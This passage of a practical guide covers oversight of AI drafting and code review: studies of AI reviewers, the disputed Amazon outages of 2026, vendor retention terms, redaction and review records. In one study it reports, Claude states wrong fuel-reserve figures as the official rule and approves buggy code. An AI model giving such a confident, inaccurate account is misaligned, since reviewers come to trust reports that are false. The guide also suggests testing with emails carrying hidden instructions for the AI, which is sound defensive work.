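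AI coding shifts work from the author to the reviewer. In the blog posts and Reddit threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, a common complaint is that agents write code faster than people can review it. Others reply that AI reviewers can take over. The researchers built a theory from 3,100 of these documents. Its central claim is that whether software gets better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review, rather than on the AI itself. The theory is based on opinions, some of which may be AI-written, so it still needs testing.

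Teams can shift some of the review work back to contributors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that reviewers rarely reject a change just because an AI wrote it. They want to see a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, a contributor who answers questions, and someone who will maintain the merged code. The shop could refuse to queue a pull request until the developer has addressed these points in his own words. For the return deadline, he would have had to quote the policy clause, which might have exposed the error before anyone reviewed the code.

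Some open-source projects already have such rules. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman's team, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories they examined. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure of AI use.

### AI as the code reviewer

Many teams now use an AI to comment on each pull request before a person reads it. This works better when the AI can infer what the code is supposed to do.

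Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of several short functions and had AI models review each function five times. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as mishandling leap years, and Claude found all of them in every run. In the second, each bug broke a convention of the function's field, such as how aircraft mechanics schedule maintenance, that the code comments didn't state. Claude's detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the bugs. The bug it never found used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known points. The code looked normal, and each time Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorting.

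The third experiment used four AI reviewers and five new functions. The table shows how many times out of five each reviewer found the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can't be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
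| How to calculate the check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel bug swapped the two reserves, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule and approved the code. A second model from another company would have helped here, since Gemini had the rule right, but not with the diagnosis codes, which all four models missed every time.

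Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are tests that state a required result in near-ordinary language. They caught every bug in all three experiments, but he wrote them knowing where the bugs were, so the comparison is biased in their favor. The experiments were also very small. Newer models may know more of these conventions, but they can't learn a company's unpublished rules from their training.

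In the first run of the second experiment, the code comments accidentally stated the correct convention, so Claude could compare the code with the rule. A shop can supply the rule deliberately by giving the AI reviewer its returns policy with the pull request. An AI that has read "30 days from delivery" has a fair chance of noticing a calculation that starts from dispatch.

Security flaws depend less on a company's own rules. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) proved that certain AI-written programs were vulnerable by using a mathematical solver to find an input that triggers the fault. A typical program reserves memory for a list by multiplying the number of items by four bytes. With 1,073,741,825 items, the result is too big for a 32-bit number and wraps round to four. The program then reserves only enough memory for one item and writes the rest over whatever lies beyond it.

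When prompted to review 89 of these programs for security, the models that had written them identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable, with individual models ranging from 67% to 100%. Six conventional scanning tools together missed 97.8% of the proven flaws. A separate security review by the model is therefore worth running, since a model can find many of its own mistakes when prompted.

Every program in the test behind the 78.7% figure was vulnerable, so the result doesn't measure false alarms. The test used old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models would probably do better. Blain and Noiseux also developed the analysis tool that found the flaws, and most of the flaws the scanners missed were the kind it is built to prove.

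Zhong and colleagues found that real projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. The adopted AI suggestions also made the code longer and more complex than the human ones did. A rejected suggestion isn't necessarily wrong, but a developer who reads six to find one worth using has less time to check the change. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked why the author had made a choice and shared knowledge about the project. Asking why might have brought the return policy into the discussion.

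An AI reviewer is most useful for common bugs and known kinds of security flaw. It should run before the human review so that the person can concentrate on whether the change does what the business needs. In Zhong's data, when an agent reviewed an agent-written pull request, it was nearly always the agent that had written the code (872 of 928 conversations). Zietsman's results suggest using a different company's model instead, though neither arrangement lets the reviewer check the code against a rule it hasn't been given.

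### The Amazon outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week. During one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. AI's role in the incidents and Amazon's response are in dispute.

*After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times story carried by Ars Technica, describes a briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

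Amazon denied that it had introduced such a requirement. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, gives both accounts. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as fact and leaves out the denial.

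Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its controls in some form. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document and that the later one omitted the reference to AI. She also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" that required engineers to document their changes and get two reviews before altering any of 335 critical systems.

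The accounts may be compatible. Amazon could enforce a rule for every change to a critical system and still truthfully deny having a rule specifically about AI. Treadwell's email might also have described a plan that Amazon later dropped. Both explanations are guesses, and the case is poor evidence that AI-written code caused the outages or that senior approval prevents them.

If Amazon's account is right, a review gate for AI-written code would have missed the incident, because a person made the change. The fault resembles the one in the coat email, and the same remedies apply. Staged deployment can also limit how far such a mistake spreads.

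Senior approval also takes up scarce time. If one senior engineer approves two changes a day from each of six colleagues and spends 20 minutes on each change, the job takes four hours a day. Engineers in a hurry can also avoid a rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes by not mentioning the AI. The reported rule for 335 critical systems is easier to enforce, because the software can identify which system a change affects regardless of who or what wrote it.

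## What should vendor review check, and which data may the tool receive?

The shop can build its own review gate, but the AI that writes the drafts usually comes from another company, which can change the model, settings or data terms after the shop has approved them. In a vendor review, the buyer examines an AI supplier's product, security, data handling and contract, both before use and after changes. The review should start by establishing exactly what the shop is buying, because a good audit report is useful only if it covers that product.

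### The exact product and account

A supplier may sell several products under different terms. OpenAI says customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare control how long it keeps their data, but it doesn't list ChatGPT Business among those products. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the rules for companies, and its *How long do you store my data?* gives a different set for individuals. Individuals can allow Anthropic to use their chats to improve its models. An employee who pastes a customer's email into a personal account therefore puts that email under terms the employer never agreed to.

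Retention periods vary further when the shop's software calls a model directly through an API. OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, whichever function the software calls. Its Responses function also stores each reply for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, and its Conversations function stores text until the customer deletes it. A developer can therefore lengthen the shop's retention period by changing a line of code.

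The approval should record the product, plan, functions in use and settings that matter. An administrator can compare an entry such as "OpenAI API, Responses, storage off, web search off" with the live system, but "We use OpenAI" is too vague to check.

### The model and the companies behind it

A help-desk product may send each email to a second company's model, which runs on a third company's servers. The shop should ask which model and version the product uses, which company hosts it, and the names of all subcontractors that handle the text. It should also ask what each company keeps and for how long.

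The company that holds the data can differ even for the same model. When customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the cloud provider holds any retained text. Connected tools add more companies to review. OpenAI warns that data sent to an outside tool falls under that tool's own retention policy.

Suppliers also add AI to products that customers already have. The University of California's standard terms bar suppliers from using AI systems with its institutional information unless the university has consented in writing or the statement of work allows it. The UC AI Council's *Risk Assessment Guide* says that if a supplier declines to answer a question, the buyer should treat that item as a risk.

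### What security certificates establish

Vendors often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls. Every report covers security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

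OpenAI says its SOC 2 audit confirmed its security and confidentiality controls. A buyer should ask for the report itself and check which products and dates it covers and which exceptions the auditor found. The buyer should also read the list of controls the auditor expects customers to operate, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate means that an outside body found a working system of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. The certificate covers only the parts of the company named in its scope.

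Both documents give evidence about leaks and management, but neither measures how often drafts are wrong. A supplier could hold both and still sell a tool that misstates the returns period in one reply out of ten, so the shop has to get evidence about errors elsewhere.

### A test on the shop's own emails

The UC guide suggests asking suppliers what percentage of responses in their tests were false positives or false negatives. Those figures describe the supplier's tasks, so the shop also needs to know how the tool handles the shop's own returns policy.

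The shop could take 300 past emails and have experienced staff write the right answer to each before anyone sees a draft. The set should include some awkward emails, such as one asking a question the shop's documents don't answer or one containing hidden instructions for the AI. The tool then drafts replies under the exact settings the shop plans to use, and staff mark them against the answers written earlier.

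If 15 of the 300 drafts contain an error, the measured error rate is 5%, and the true rate is plausibly between 3% and 8%. Even 3% is above the 1.7% at which checking becomes worthwhile in the earlier example, so the shop would need a reviewer for these emails. The shop should count errors separately for refunds, deliveries and other kinds of message.

Staff shouldn't run this test in a free trial account with real customers' emails. The State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) applies the same security rules to development and live systems that handle level 3 data, a sensitive class. A shop can follow the same principle by redacting the test emails or signing the contract before the test.

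### What the supplier may do with the data

Training on customers' data means using it to adjust future models. This is the hardest use to reverse, because a supplier can't simply delete one email from a finished model. Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only if the customer opts in. If the contract permits it, Anthropic may anonymise a company's data for research or statistics and then keep the data longer, so the shop should look for that clause.

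The two suppliers' published terms for businesses in late 2026 differ on several other points.

| Question | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it normally keep prompts and drafts? | Up to 30 days in misuse logs, and longer in some functions | Up to 30 days, but at least 30 for its most capable models |
| What can it keep for longer? | Data it needs to prevent harm or obey the law | Flagged text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7, feedback for 5 |
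| Can a customer arrange zero retention? | Yes, with approval, but OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models | Yes, by agreement, with restrictions for the most capable models |
| Can staff read retained text? | It depends on the arrangement; under one of them, staff may review flagged text | For the most capable models, only approved reviewers, mainly when software flags the text |

Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years, including what users submit through its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If a reviewer clicks "thumbs down" on a bad draft, Anthropic may store a customer's complaint for that long. The shop should have its reviewers report bad drafts in its own system instead.

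When a user deletes a chat in one of Anthropic's business products, the chat disappears from the user's history immediately, but Anthropic has up to 30 days to delete it from its storage.

"Zero retention" has exceptions too. OpenAI may keep an encrypted working form of a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. It also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Some functions, including file storage, still store data.

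A vendor can store data in one place and process it in another. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose among ten regions for storage, but it keeps processing in the chosen region only for the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a British shop selects the UK, OpenAI stores its data there but may still process its emails elsewhere. Choosing a region adds 10% to the price of eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

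Suppliers have a safety reason to keep text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. Anthropic therefore required 30 days' retention for its most capable models from 9 June 2026, even for customers who had arranged zero retention for other models.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different solution. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, automated systems look for patterns in it, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic opened a similar option to public testing in November. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that customers keep the text in their own cloud storage and encrypt it with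 their own keys, and that the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses.

Both designs still require somebody to store the emails. The shop has to pay for the storage, decide who can open the emails and keep them secure, which is more practical for a bank than for a business with no security staff.

### A court can override deletion

The law can override a supplier's promise to delete data. On 13 May 2025, a US magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*).

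Willison noted that the order to preserve user data covered supposedly temporary chats and paying customers' API outputs, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that OpenAI challenged the order, but a district judge refused to reconsider it on 26 June.

OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve data lasted about four and a half months. In October, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). According to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, OpenAI could resume deleting data from 26 September, with some exceptions.

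If the shop's software had drafted the coat reply through an ordinary API account in May 2025, OpenAI would have had to keep the draft well beyond the promised 30 days, even though the shop had no part in this lawsuit. No contract with the supplier could have prevented that. The shop could ask for notice of any court order to retain its data, where the law allows notice, but sending less data is the surest protection.

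### Which data may go to which tool

A data class is a label that decides which tools may receive the data. The University of California uses four classes, P1 to P4, and a shop can do the same with plainer names:

- **Public** data is anything already published, such as the returns policy.
- **Internal** data would do little harm outside, such as a draft help page.
- **Confidential** data includes customers' names, orders and complaints.
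- **Restricted** data could do serious harm, such as health details, identity documents and bank account numbers.

The table gives a suggested rule for small businesses for each combination of class and tool. The law may be stricter in health care, finance or government.

| Data class | Personal account | Business account on standard terms | Business account with zero retention or customer-held storage | Model on the shop's own computers |
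|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Internal | Never | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Confidential | Never | Only what the draft needs, without names or contact details | Only what the draft needs | Only what the draft needs, for staff who handle the case |
| Restricted | Never | Never | Only with written approval for that use | Only with written approval for that use, and with every access logged |

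A document is classified by the most sensitive item in it, and any draft based on the document gets the same classification. For example, an order record becomes restricted if someone has typed a customer's illness into the notes field. Passwords and full card numbers should never go to these tools, because they aren't needed to write a reply.

The option in the last column isn't necessarily the safest, because the shop must do all the security work. A model on the shop's own computers can still show one customer's complaint to an employee who has no reason to see it.

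Stanford University advises against using moderate-risk or high-risk data with outside tools that its approved agreements don't cover. Oregon asks for much more for level 3 data. The model may receive only the fields it needs for the task, the connection may not cross the public internet, and the supplier must agree to zero retention. The state is still developing the detailed rules.

### Redacting one email

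Most customer emails contain more than a model needs. Suppose the customer with the £85 coat had written this on 20 March:

> Hello, my coat came on 2 March (order 48213) and it's too small. Can I still get my £85 back? I paid with the card ending 4471. The zip also broke the first time I wore it. I'm having an operation on Monday and can't get to a post office until mid-April, so please text my sister on 07700 900123. Anna Marsh, 14 Mill Lane, Leeds

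The shop could send the model this version:

> Hello, my coat came on 2 March (ORDER) and it's too small. Can I still get my £85 back? The zip also broke the first time I wore it. I can't get to a post office until mid-April, so please text CONTACT. CUSTOMER

The model also needs the date of the email, the delivery date from the order record, the current returns policy and the list of what a refund reply must contain. With these, it can work out that the return period ends on 1 April, address the broken zip and suggest a courier collection, all without the customer's name, address or payment details.

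The operation is a health detail, so under the table above it can't go to a business account on standard terms. But careless redaction can create an omission that wasn't in the customer's email. If the software deleted the whole sentence, the model would probably tell a woman recovering from surgery to post the coat by 1 April, so the redacted version removes the medical reason but keeps its consequence.

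A simple filter can't make that kind of change, so the shop needs an employee or a model it is allowed to use with restricted data. Software is enough for routine identifiers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes a standalone model, released in April, that finds names and bank account numbers in text. Its weights are public, so a company can run it on its own computers before any data leaves them.

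Redaction filters miss some identifiers. If a filter finds 98% of them and each email contains five, about 10% of emails will still contain at least one (1 − 0.98^5), or about 19 emails a day out of 200. Redaction therefore reduces the harm from a leak or a court order, but it doesn't make a personal account acceptable.

After the model drafts the reply, the shop's own software replaces CUSTOMER and CONTACT with the real details. The reviewer should see this finished message beside the original email, since the redacted copy would hide a wrong name or anything the filter removed by mistake. The shop can also run part of its 300-email test with and without redaction to see whether redaction makes the drafts worse.

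Under EU and UK law, an email with placeholders is still personal data for the shop, because the shop can put the names back. The shop therefore still needs a proper contract with the supplier.

### Legal duties and good practice

EU and UK data protection law requires a written contract when one company processes personal data for another. The supplier must follow the customer's documented instructions, keep the data secure, get authorisation for subcontractors and delete or return the data when the service ends. It must also report a breach to the customer without undue delay. In the United States, a hospital generally needs a special agreement before a supplier handles patients' records. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer one, but their agreements cover only certain functions and settings.

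US federal purchasing rules bind agencies and, through contracts, the companies that sell to them. *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) summarises the main memorandum, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers risk management and making different suppliers' systems work together. PilieroMazza's *OMB Issues Memoranda on Use and Acquisition of AI by Federal Agencies* adds that contracts must state clearly who owns the data and the intellectual property.

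According to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, a later memorandum requires suppliers to document how they trained the model and reduced its risks, along with its scores on tests of accuracy and bias. They must also supply a user guide, an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report problems.

The newest federal rule comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a June draft on safeguarding data in language models, which followed industry backlash against a March version. PilieroMazza explains that the June draft applied only where a language model would process government data. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency issued its policy on 1 October,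 ahead of formal rulemaking. Robles (2026) writes in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the language took effect on 19 October and includes some changes that industry groups requested.

These purchasing rules don't bind a private shop that sells coats to the public. The 2024 generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. It recommends extending supplier checks to privacy, security and intellectual property, obtaining the right to evaluate the supplier, and planning for the supplier's failure. SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are also voluntary unless a customer or regulator demands them.

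Still, these rules are a good source of minimum terms. Oregon's list for level 3 data is the most specific. The supplier may use the data only to deliver the service, may not train on it, must report a breach within 24 hours, must allow audits and must provide an outside certification. A shop could reasonably ask for these terms in its own contract:

- no training on the shop's data without written consent
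- a stated retention period, with confirmation when the supplier destroys the data
- notice of a breach within 24 hours
- a current list of subcontractors, with notice before it changes
- notice before the supplier changes the model, the default settings or the data terms
- documents on the model's training, tests and known limits

A deadline of "within 24 hours" is stricter than the European "without undue delay" and much easier to enforce. Buyers are most likely to forget the term requiring notice of changes, and the events of 2026 show why it matters.

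A small business will rarely persuade a large AI company to rewrite its terms, but it can compare the published terms of several suppliers, choose the account type with the best terms, and keep the most sensitive data out of the tool. If no supplier offers acceptable terms for a use, staff can write the replies for that use themselves.

### Why approval has to be renewed

An approval describes a product on one date. The table lists changes at a single supplier, Anthropic, over less than six months.

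| Date in 2026 | Change | What a customer had to check again |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its new top models | Which data staff could send |
| 12 June | It withdrew both models from all customers | Which approved model could replace them |
| 1 July | It restored access | Whether to switch back |
| 14 August | An automated checker became the default in Claude Code on several plans | Whether staff still approved commands |
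| 22 October | Anthropic announced the same default for most of its apps on several plans | Whether the apps could act without asking |
| November | It opened customer-held storage to public testing | Whether to change the retention arrangement |

From 14 August, Anthropic replaced a human control with an automated one for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, citing the experiment on dangerous commands.

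The change may well have made those sessions safer. But a company with the policy "a developer approves every command" could have been breaking it the next morning without anyone there deciding to. Administrators could prevent this by setting the default for the whole organisation or turning the automated mode off. The change didn't affect teams whose administrator had already set a default. Enterprise and API customers had to opt in at first, though Anthropic planned to change their default later.

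The same company still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. A shop can't assume that a default suits its riskiest use just because it suits most customers. It also shouldn't rely on the approval prompt in a supplier's product as its review gate, since the supplier can remove the prompt. The shop's own release service should hold the permission to send.

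The June withdrawal was sudden and unrelated to the quality of the drafts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a US export control directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from the two models. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

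A shop that relied on Fable 5 would have gone 19 days without it. At 200 emails a day, that is 3,800 replies, which would take staff more than 250 hours to write by hand at four minutes each. A replacement model chosen in a hurry has an unknown error rate and perhaps different data terms, so the shop should review and test a second model in advance. Its software shouldn't switch automatically to a model that nobody has approved.

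Less dramatic vendor changes also need a new review. OpenAI shut down its Videos API on 24 September 2026. It can also end zero data retention for particular models after written notice. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models with special retention rules, two of them added on 9 November. Eligible customers can temporarily use three of the six with zero data retention, but Anthropic may withdraw this option.

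The UC guide asks for a new assessment when someone wants to use a model for a different purpose or with different data, and at regular intervals in any case. A shop could give each approval an expiry date six months away and end it early if any of these change:

- the model or its version
- a default setting that affects approval, storage or outside tools
- the terms on training, retention, staff access or location
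- the list of subcontractors
- the kind of data or message the shop uses the tool for

One named employee should receive the supplier's notices and compare the live settings with the approved ones each month. If the data terms change, rereading the contract and the data table may be enough. For a new model, the shop should rerun its 300 emails, along with some recent ones that nobody has used to adjust the prompts.

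If the old model made errors in 15 of the 300 drafts and the new one in 9, the difference could easily be due to chance. Until a larger sample confirms the improvement, the reviewers should check as thoroughly as before.

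## What records show that the review took place?

A current vendor approval shows that the shop chose its drafting tool with care, but not that anyone checked a particular email. For that the shop needs oversight records, meaning stored evidence of who reviewed which output, against what, and with what result. It should keep three kinds, because each answers a different question:

- the approval of the use, which shows that the shop decided to use AI for this task and on what terms
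- a record of each reviewed item, which shows what happened to one draft
- evidence that the gate works, such as planted-error results, which shows whether reviewers find mistakes

The State of Oregon has a good model for recording the approval of a use. An agency that wants to use AI with a public audience must publish a plain-language disclosure of two or three pages. It names the purpose, owner, vendor, model version and class of data, and states where people review the output and how residents can get a mistake corrected. It also includes a dated log of changes to the model, data, prompts and controls. The shop's version could be a private, one-page document with the risk tier added. The change log is most worth copying, because someone investigating an email from March could use it to see which prompt and settings were in use when the email was drafted.

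### One item record, filled in

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend an auditable chain linking the source data, recommendation, decision, action and effect, with a minimum set of fields for each stage. For a refund email, a single record can cover all five stages. The table shows such a record for the coat email, with invented version numbers and times.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Customer's email of 20 March, linked to order 48213 |
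| Model and prompt | Model version 3.1, refund prompt of 2 February |
| Draft | "Our refund period is 14 days, so we are unable to refund your order." |
| Automated checks | Recipient and order: passed |
| Sources shown | Order record (delivered 2 March); returns policy, version 8, clause 2 |
| Reviewer | R14, authorised for refunds up to £200 |
| Decision | Edited, then approved |
| Change | Refusal became acceptance |
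| Reason | Wrong policy: draft used 14 days, policy gives 30 |
| Released version | "You can return the coat until 1 April, and we will refund £85 when it reaches us." |
| Time | Opened 10:14, approved 10:16, sent 10:16 |
| Later events | None by 1 May |

Software can fill in nearly all of this. The reviewer only has to pick "wrong policy" from a list and type a few words.

The record needs both the AI's draft and the released email, because the released email alone would not show the AI's mistake. It needs the policy's version number because the policy may change before anyone investigates. The last field stays open so that staff can add a complaint or a correction. Nobody, including the reviewer, should be able to alter an existing entry. Staff correct a wrong entry by adding a new one.

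### Why an approval log proves only that someone clicked

Many systems keep much less than this, perhaps a line that reads "R14 approved, 10:16". That line shows that someone using R14's account pressed a button, but not whether they compared the deadline with the policy or approved the draft just to clear the queue.

Judges in New York can adopt a rule under which a lawyer's signature certifies careful review of an AI-assisted filing. Williams points out that the certificate indicates that a review occurred, but whether the review worked depends on failure rates that nobody has measured. A written policy doesn't show that review worked either. The law firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, and one of them still filed documents containing hallucinations.

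The person named in a log may not have done the review. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having an AI do the grading. A log of those grades would presumably have shown a person's name beside each one.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies also offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It asks instead for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

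### What stronger evidence adds

The Biro study showed that a reviewer can edit a draft without checking its facts. An edit that changes the decision, as in the coat email, is better evidence of checking than one that changes "Hi" to "Hello".

A specific reason for an edit or rejection shows what the reviewer compared. "Draft used 14 days, policy gives 30" is hard to write without opening the policy, unlike "poor quality". Specific reasons also make repeated errors easier to spot. If twelve rejections in a week mention the old refund period, the shop should look for the page that still contains it.

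Reviewers will probably approve most drafts unchanged, which leaves no edit or reason on record. If the shop has reviewers enter their own answer to a refund request before they see the draft, it should keep that entry too. An entry such as "Refund, 1 April" is evidence that the reviewer worked out the answer herself, whereas one made with the draft already on the screen may have been copied from it.

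For each planted error, the shop should record its type, the date and whether the reviewer found it. The main weakness of these results is that planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

In blind re-review, a second person checks a random sample of released emails against the sources, without knowing who approved them or what the first reviewer decided. This measures the real errors that reached customers, including kinds that nobody thought to plant in a test.

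The two measurements together give an estimate of the AI's error rate before review. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and miss 40%, and re-review finds errors in 2% of released emails, then about 5% of the AI's drafts contained errors (2% divided by 0.4). This assumes that the planted errors were about as hard to find as the real ones.

### An audit of 300 released emails

Suppose the shop releases about 4,000 emails in a month, picks 300 of them at random for blind re-review, and finds errors in six. The estimated rate of escaped errors is 2%, but with so few errors the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.7% to 4.3%. At 200 emails a day, that range runs from one or two faulty emails a day to eight or nine.

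The two ends of the range call for different actions. In the shop's earlier cost calculation, extra checking stopped paying for itself once errors fell to about 1.7% of released emails. If the true rate is 0.7%, well below that level, the shop could keep the review gate as it is or try slightly shorter checks on routine messages.

If the AI gets 5% of drafts wrong, a true error rate of 4.3% after review would mean that reviewers catch only about one error in seven. In that case, the shop should give reviewers more time per email, add a second reader for refund replies, and search past emails for the same faults.

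The shop can't tell from the audit which of these is true, but some steps make sense either way. It should write to the six customers and sort the errors by cause and by harm. If four of the six replies quote an old postage charge, correcting one page may remove most of the problem. For refund replies, where an error costs a customer money, planning for the upper end is safer until a larger audit rules it out.

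Re-reviewing 300 emails at three minutes each takes 15 hours, and re-reviewing 1,200 would take 60. If the shop found 24 errors in the 1,200, the estimated error rate would still be 2%, but the interval would narrow to about 1.3% to 3%.

Auditors miss errors too. If the auditor finds only 60% of planted errors, the six errors she found in the sample suggest a true total of about ten, or 3.3%, and the interval becomes roughly 1.2% to 7.2%.

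A random sample also includes few of the rarest messages. If one email in 20 is sensitive, the 300 will contain about 15 sensitive emails. Even if reviewers find no errors in those 15, the true error rate for sensitive emails could plausibly be as high as 18%. The shop should therefore re-review additional sensitive emails and report their error rate separately.

### What the EU's AI Act requires, and of whom

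The Act's main duties on oversight and logging apply only to high-risk systems. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them and so that they log events automatically. Organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which reproduces the legal text. They must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
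- monitor the system, and suspend its use and notify the authorities if it appears to present a risk
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work

The third duty covers logs that the system generates. Article 26 doesn't require a record of each human review, so an organisation could keep every required log and still be unable to show that its overseer had looked at anything.

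Legislators delayed these duties in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

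The delay came partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Organisations preparing now therefore have the law's text but no official European standard for logging or oversight.

None of these duties covers ordinary drafting, but Article 4 of the Act, as amended, does apply to the shop. It requires every organisation that supplies or uses AI to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though it doesn't require any employee to reach a particular level. Training reviewers on the errors that audits find would be a sensible way to meet this duty, and a dated attendance list would record the training.

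A short review record also helps a company show that text it publishes on matters of public interest is exempt from labelling.

### When a person's approval doesn't count

Under the data protection rules in the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person has a meaningful part in it. An automated decision that gets only a token sign-off therefore still counts as solely automated.

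According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban that had narrow exceptions. Organisations may now make most such decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a person intervene on request. Automated decisions that use health information or other sensitive data generally need explicit consent or a specific legal basis. An organisation that relies on a token sign-off may therefore owe people safeguards it has never set up, or may be making decisions it isn't allowed to make. The EU's own data protection law also restricts solely automated decisions.

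The UK rules cover only significant decisions, which are those with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the same two conditions. The law firm Wiggin notes that the ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision". Whether the rules apply will therefore often depend on how significant the effect is.

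Neither an advertisement for a coat nor a routine website change is a decision about a person. A refusal to refund £85 comes closer because it settles what one customer receives, but the effect is usually too small to count. A letter refusing someone credit is a much clearer case. Suppose an AI decides the applications and drafts the letters, and an employee approves 400 an hour. Nine seconds each is hardly enough to consider the applicants' circumstances, so the lender would struggle to claim that a person made the decisions.

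Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, explains that the standard for employers requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A review gate meets the first condition by design. The second depends on the reviewer's authority, so the item record should state the limit of that authority.

An ICO report on more than 30 employers found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

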